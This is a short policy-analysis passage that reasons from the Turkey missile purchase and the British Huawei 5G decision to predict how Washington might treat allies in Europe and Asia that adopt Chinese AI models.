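When an ally buys sensitive technology from a rival, the United States has tended to withhold technology but keep its security guarantee in place. Turkey, a NATO member, received Russian air-defence missiles in 2019. The United States expelled it from the F-35 programme and later imposed sanctions on its arms agency, but Turkey stayed in NATO. In January 2020, Britain decided to let the Chinese company Huawei supply part of its 5G network, although the United States had hinted that it might share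 less intelligence. Britain reversed the decision that July, after new American sanctions restricted Huawei's access to chips, making it a riskier supplier.

On that record, a European ally that put Chinese AI into its power grid or armed forces would probably lose early access to American models and some shared intelligence before it lost military protection. If Washington had already cut off its AI, the ally would have no early access left to lose. Selling China advanced chip-making equipment would provoke Washington far more.

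Japan and South Korea are less able to turn to China. They host American forces, whose commanders would be unlikely to share data with a headquarters that ran on Chinese AI. Japan would also depend on China for new models in a crisis in which China might be the attacker. It could still use Chinese weights in its factories, where Brookings expects cheap foreign models to remain useful, and pay more for American or domestic AI in its defence ministry.
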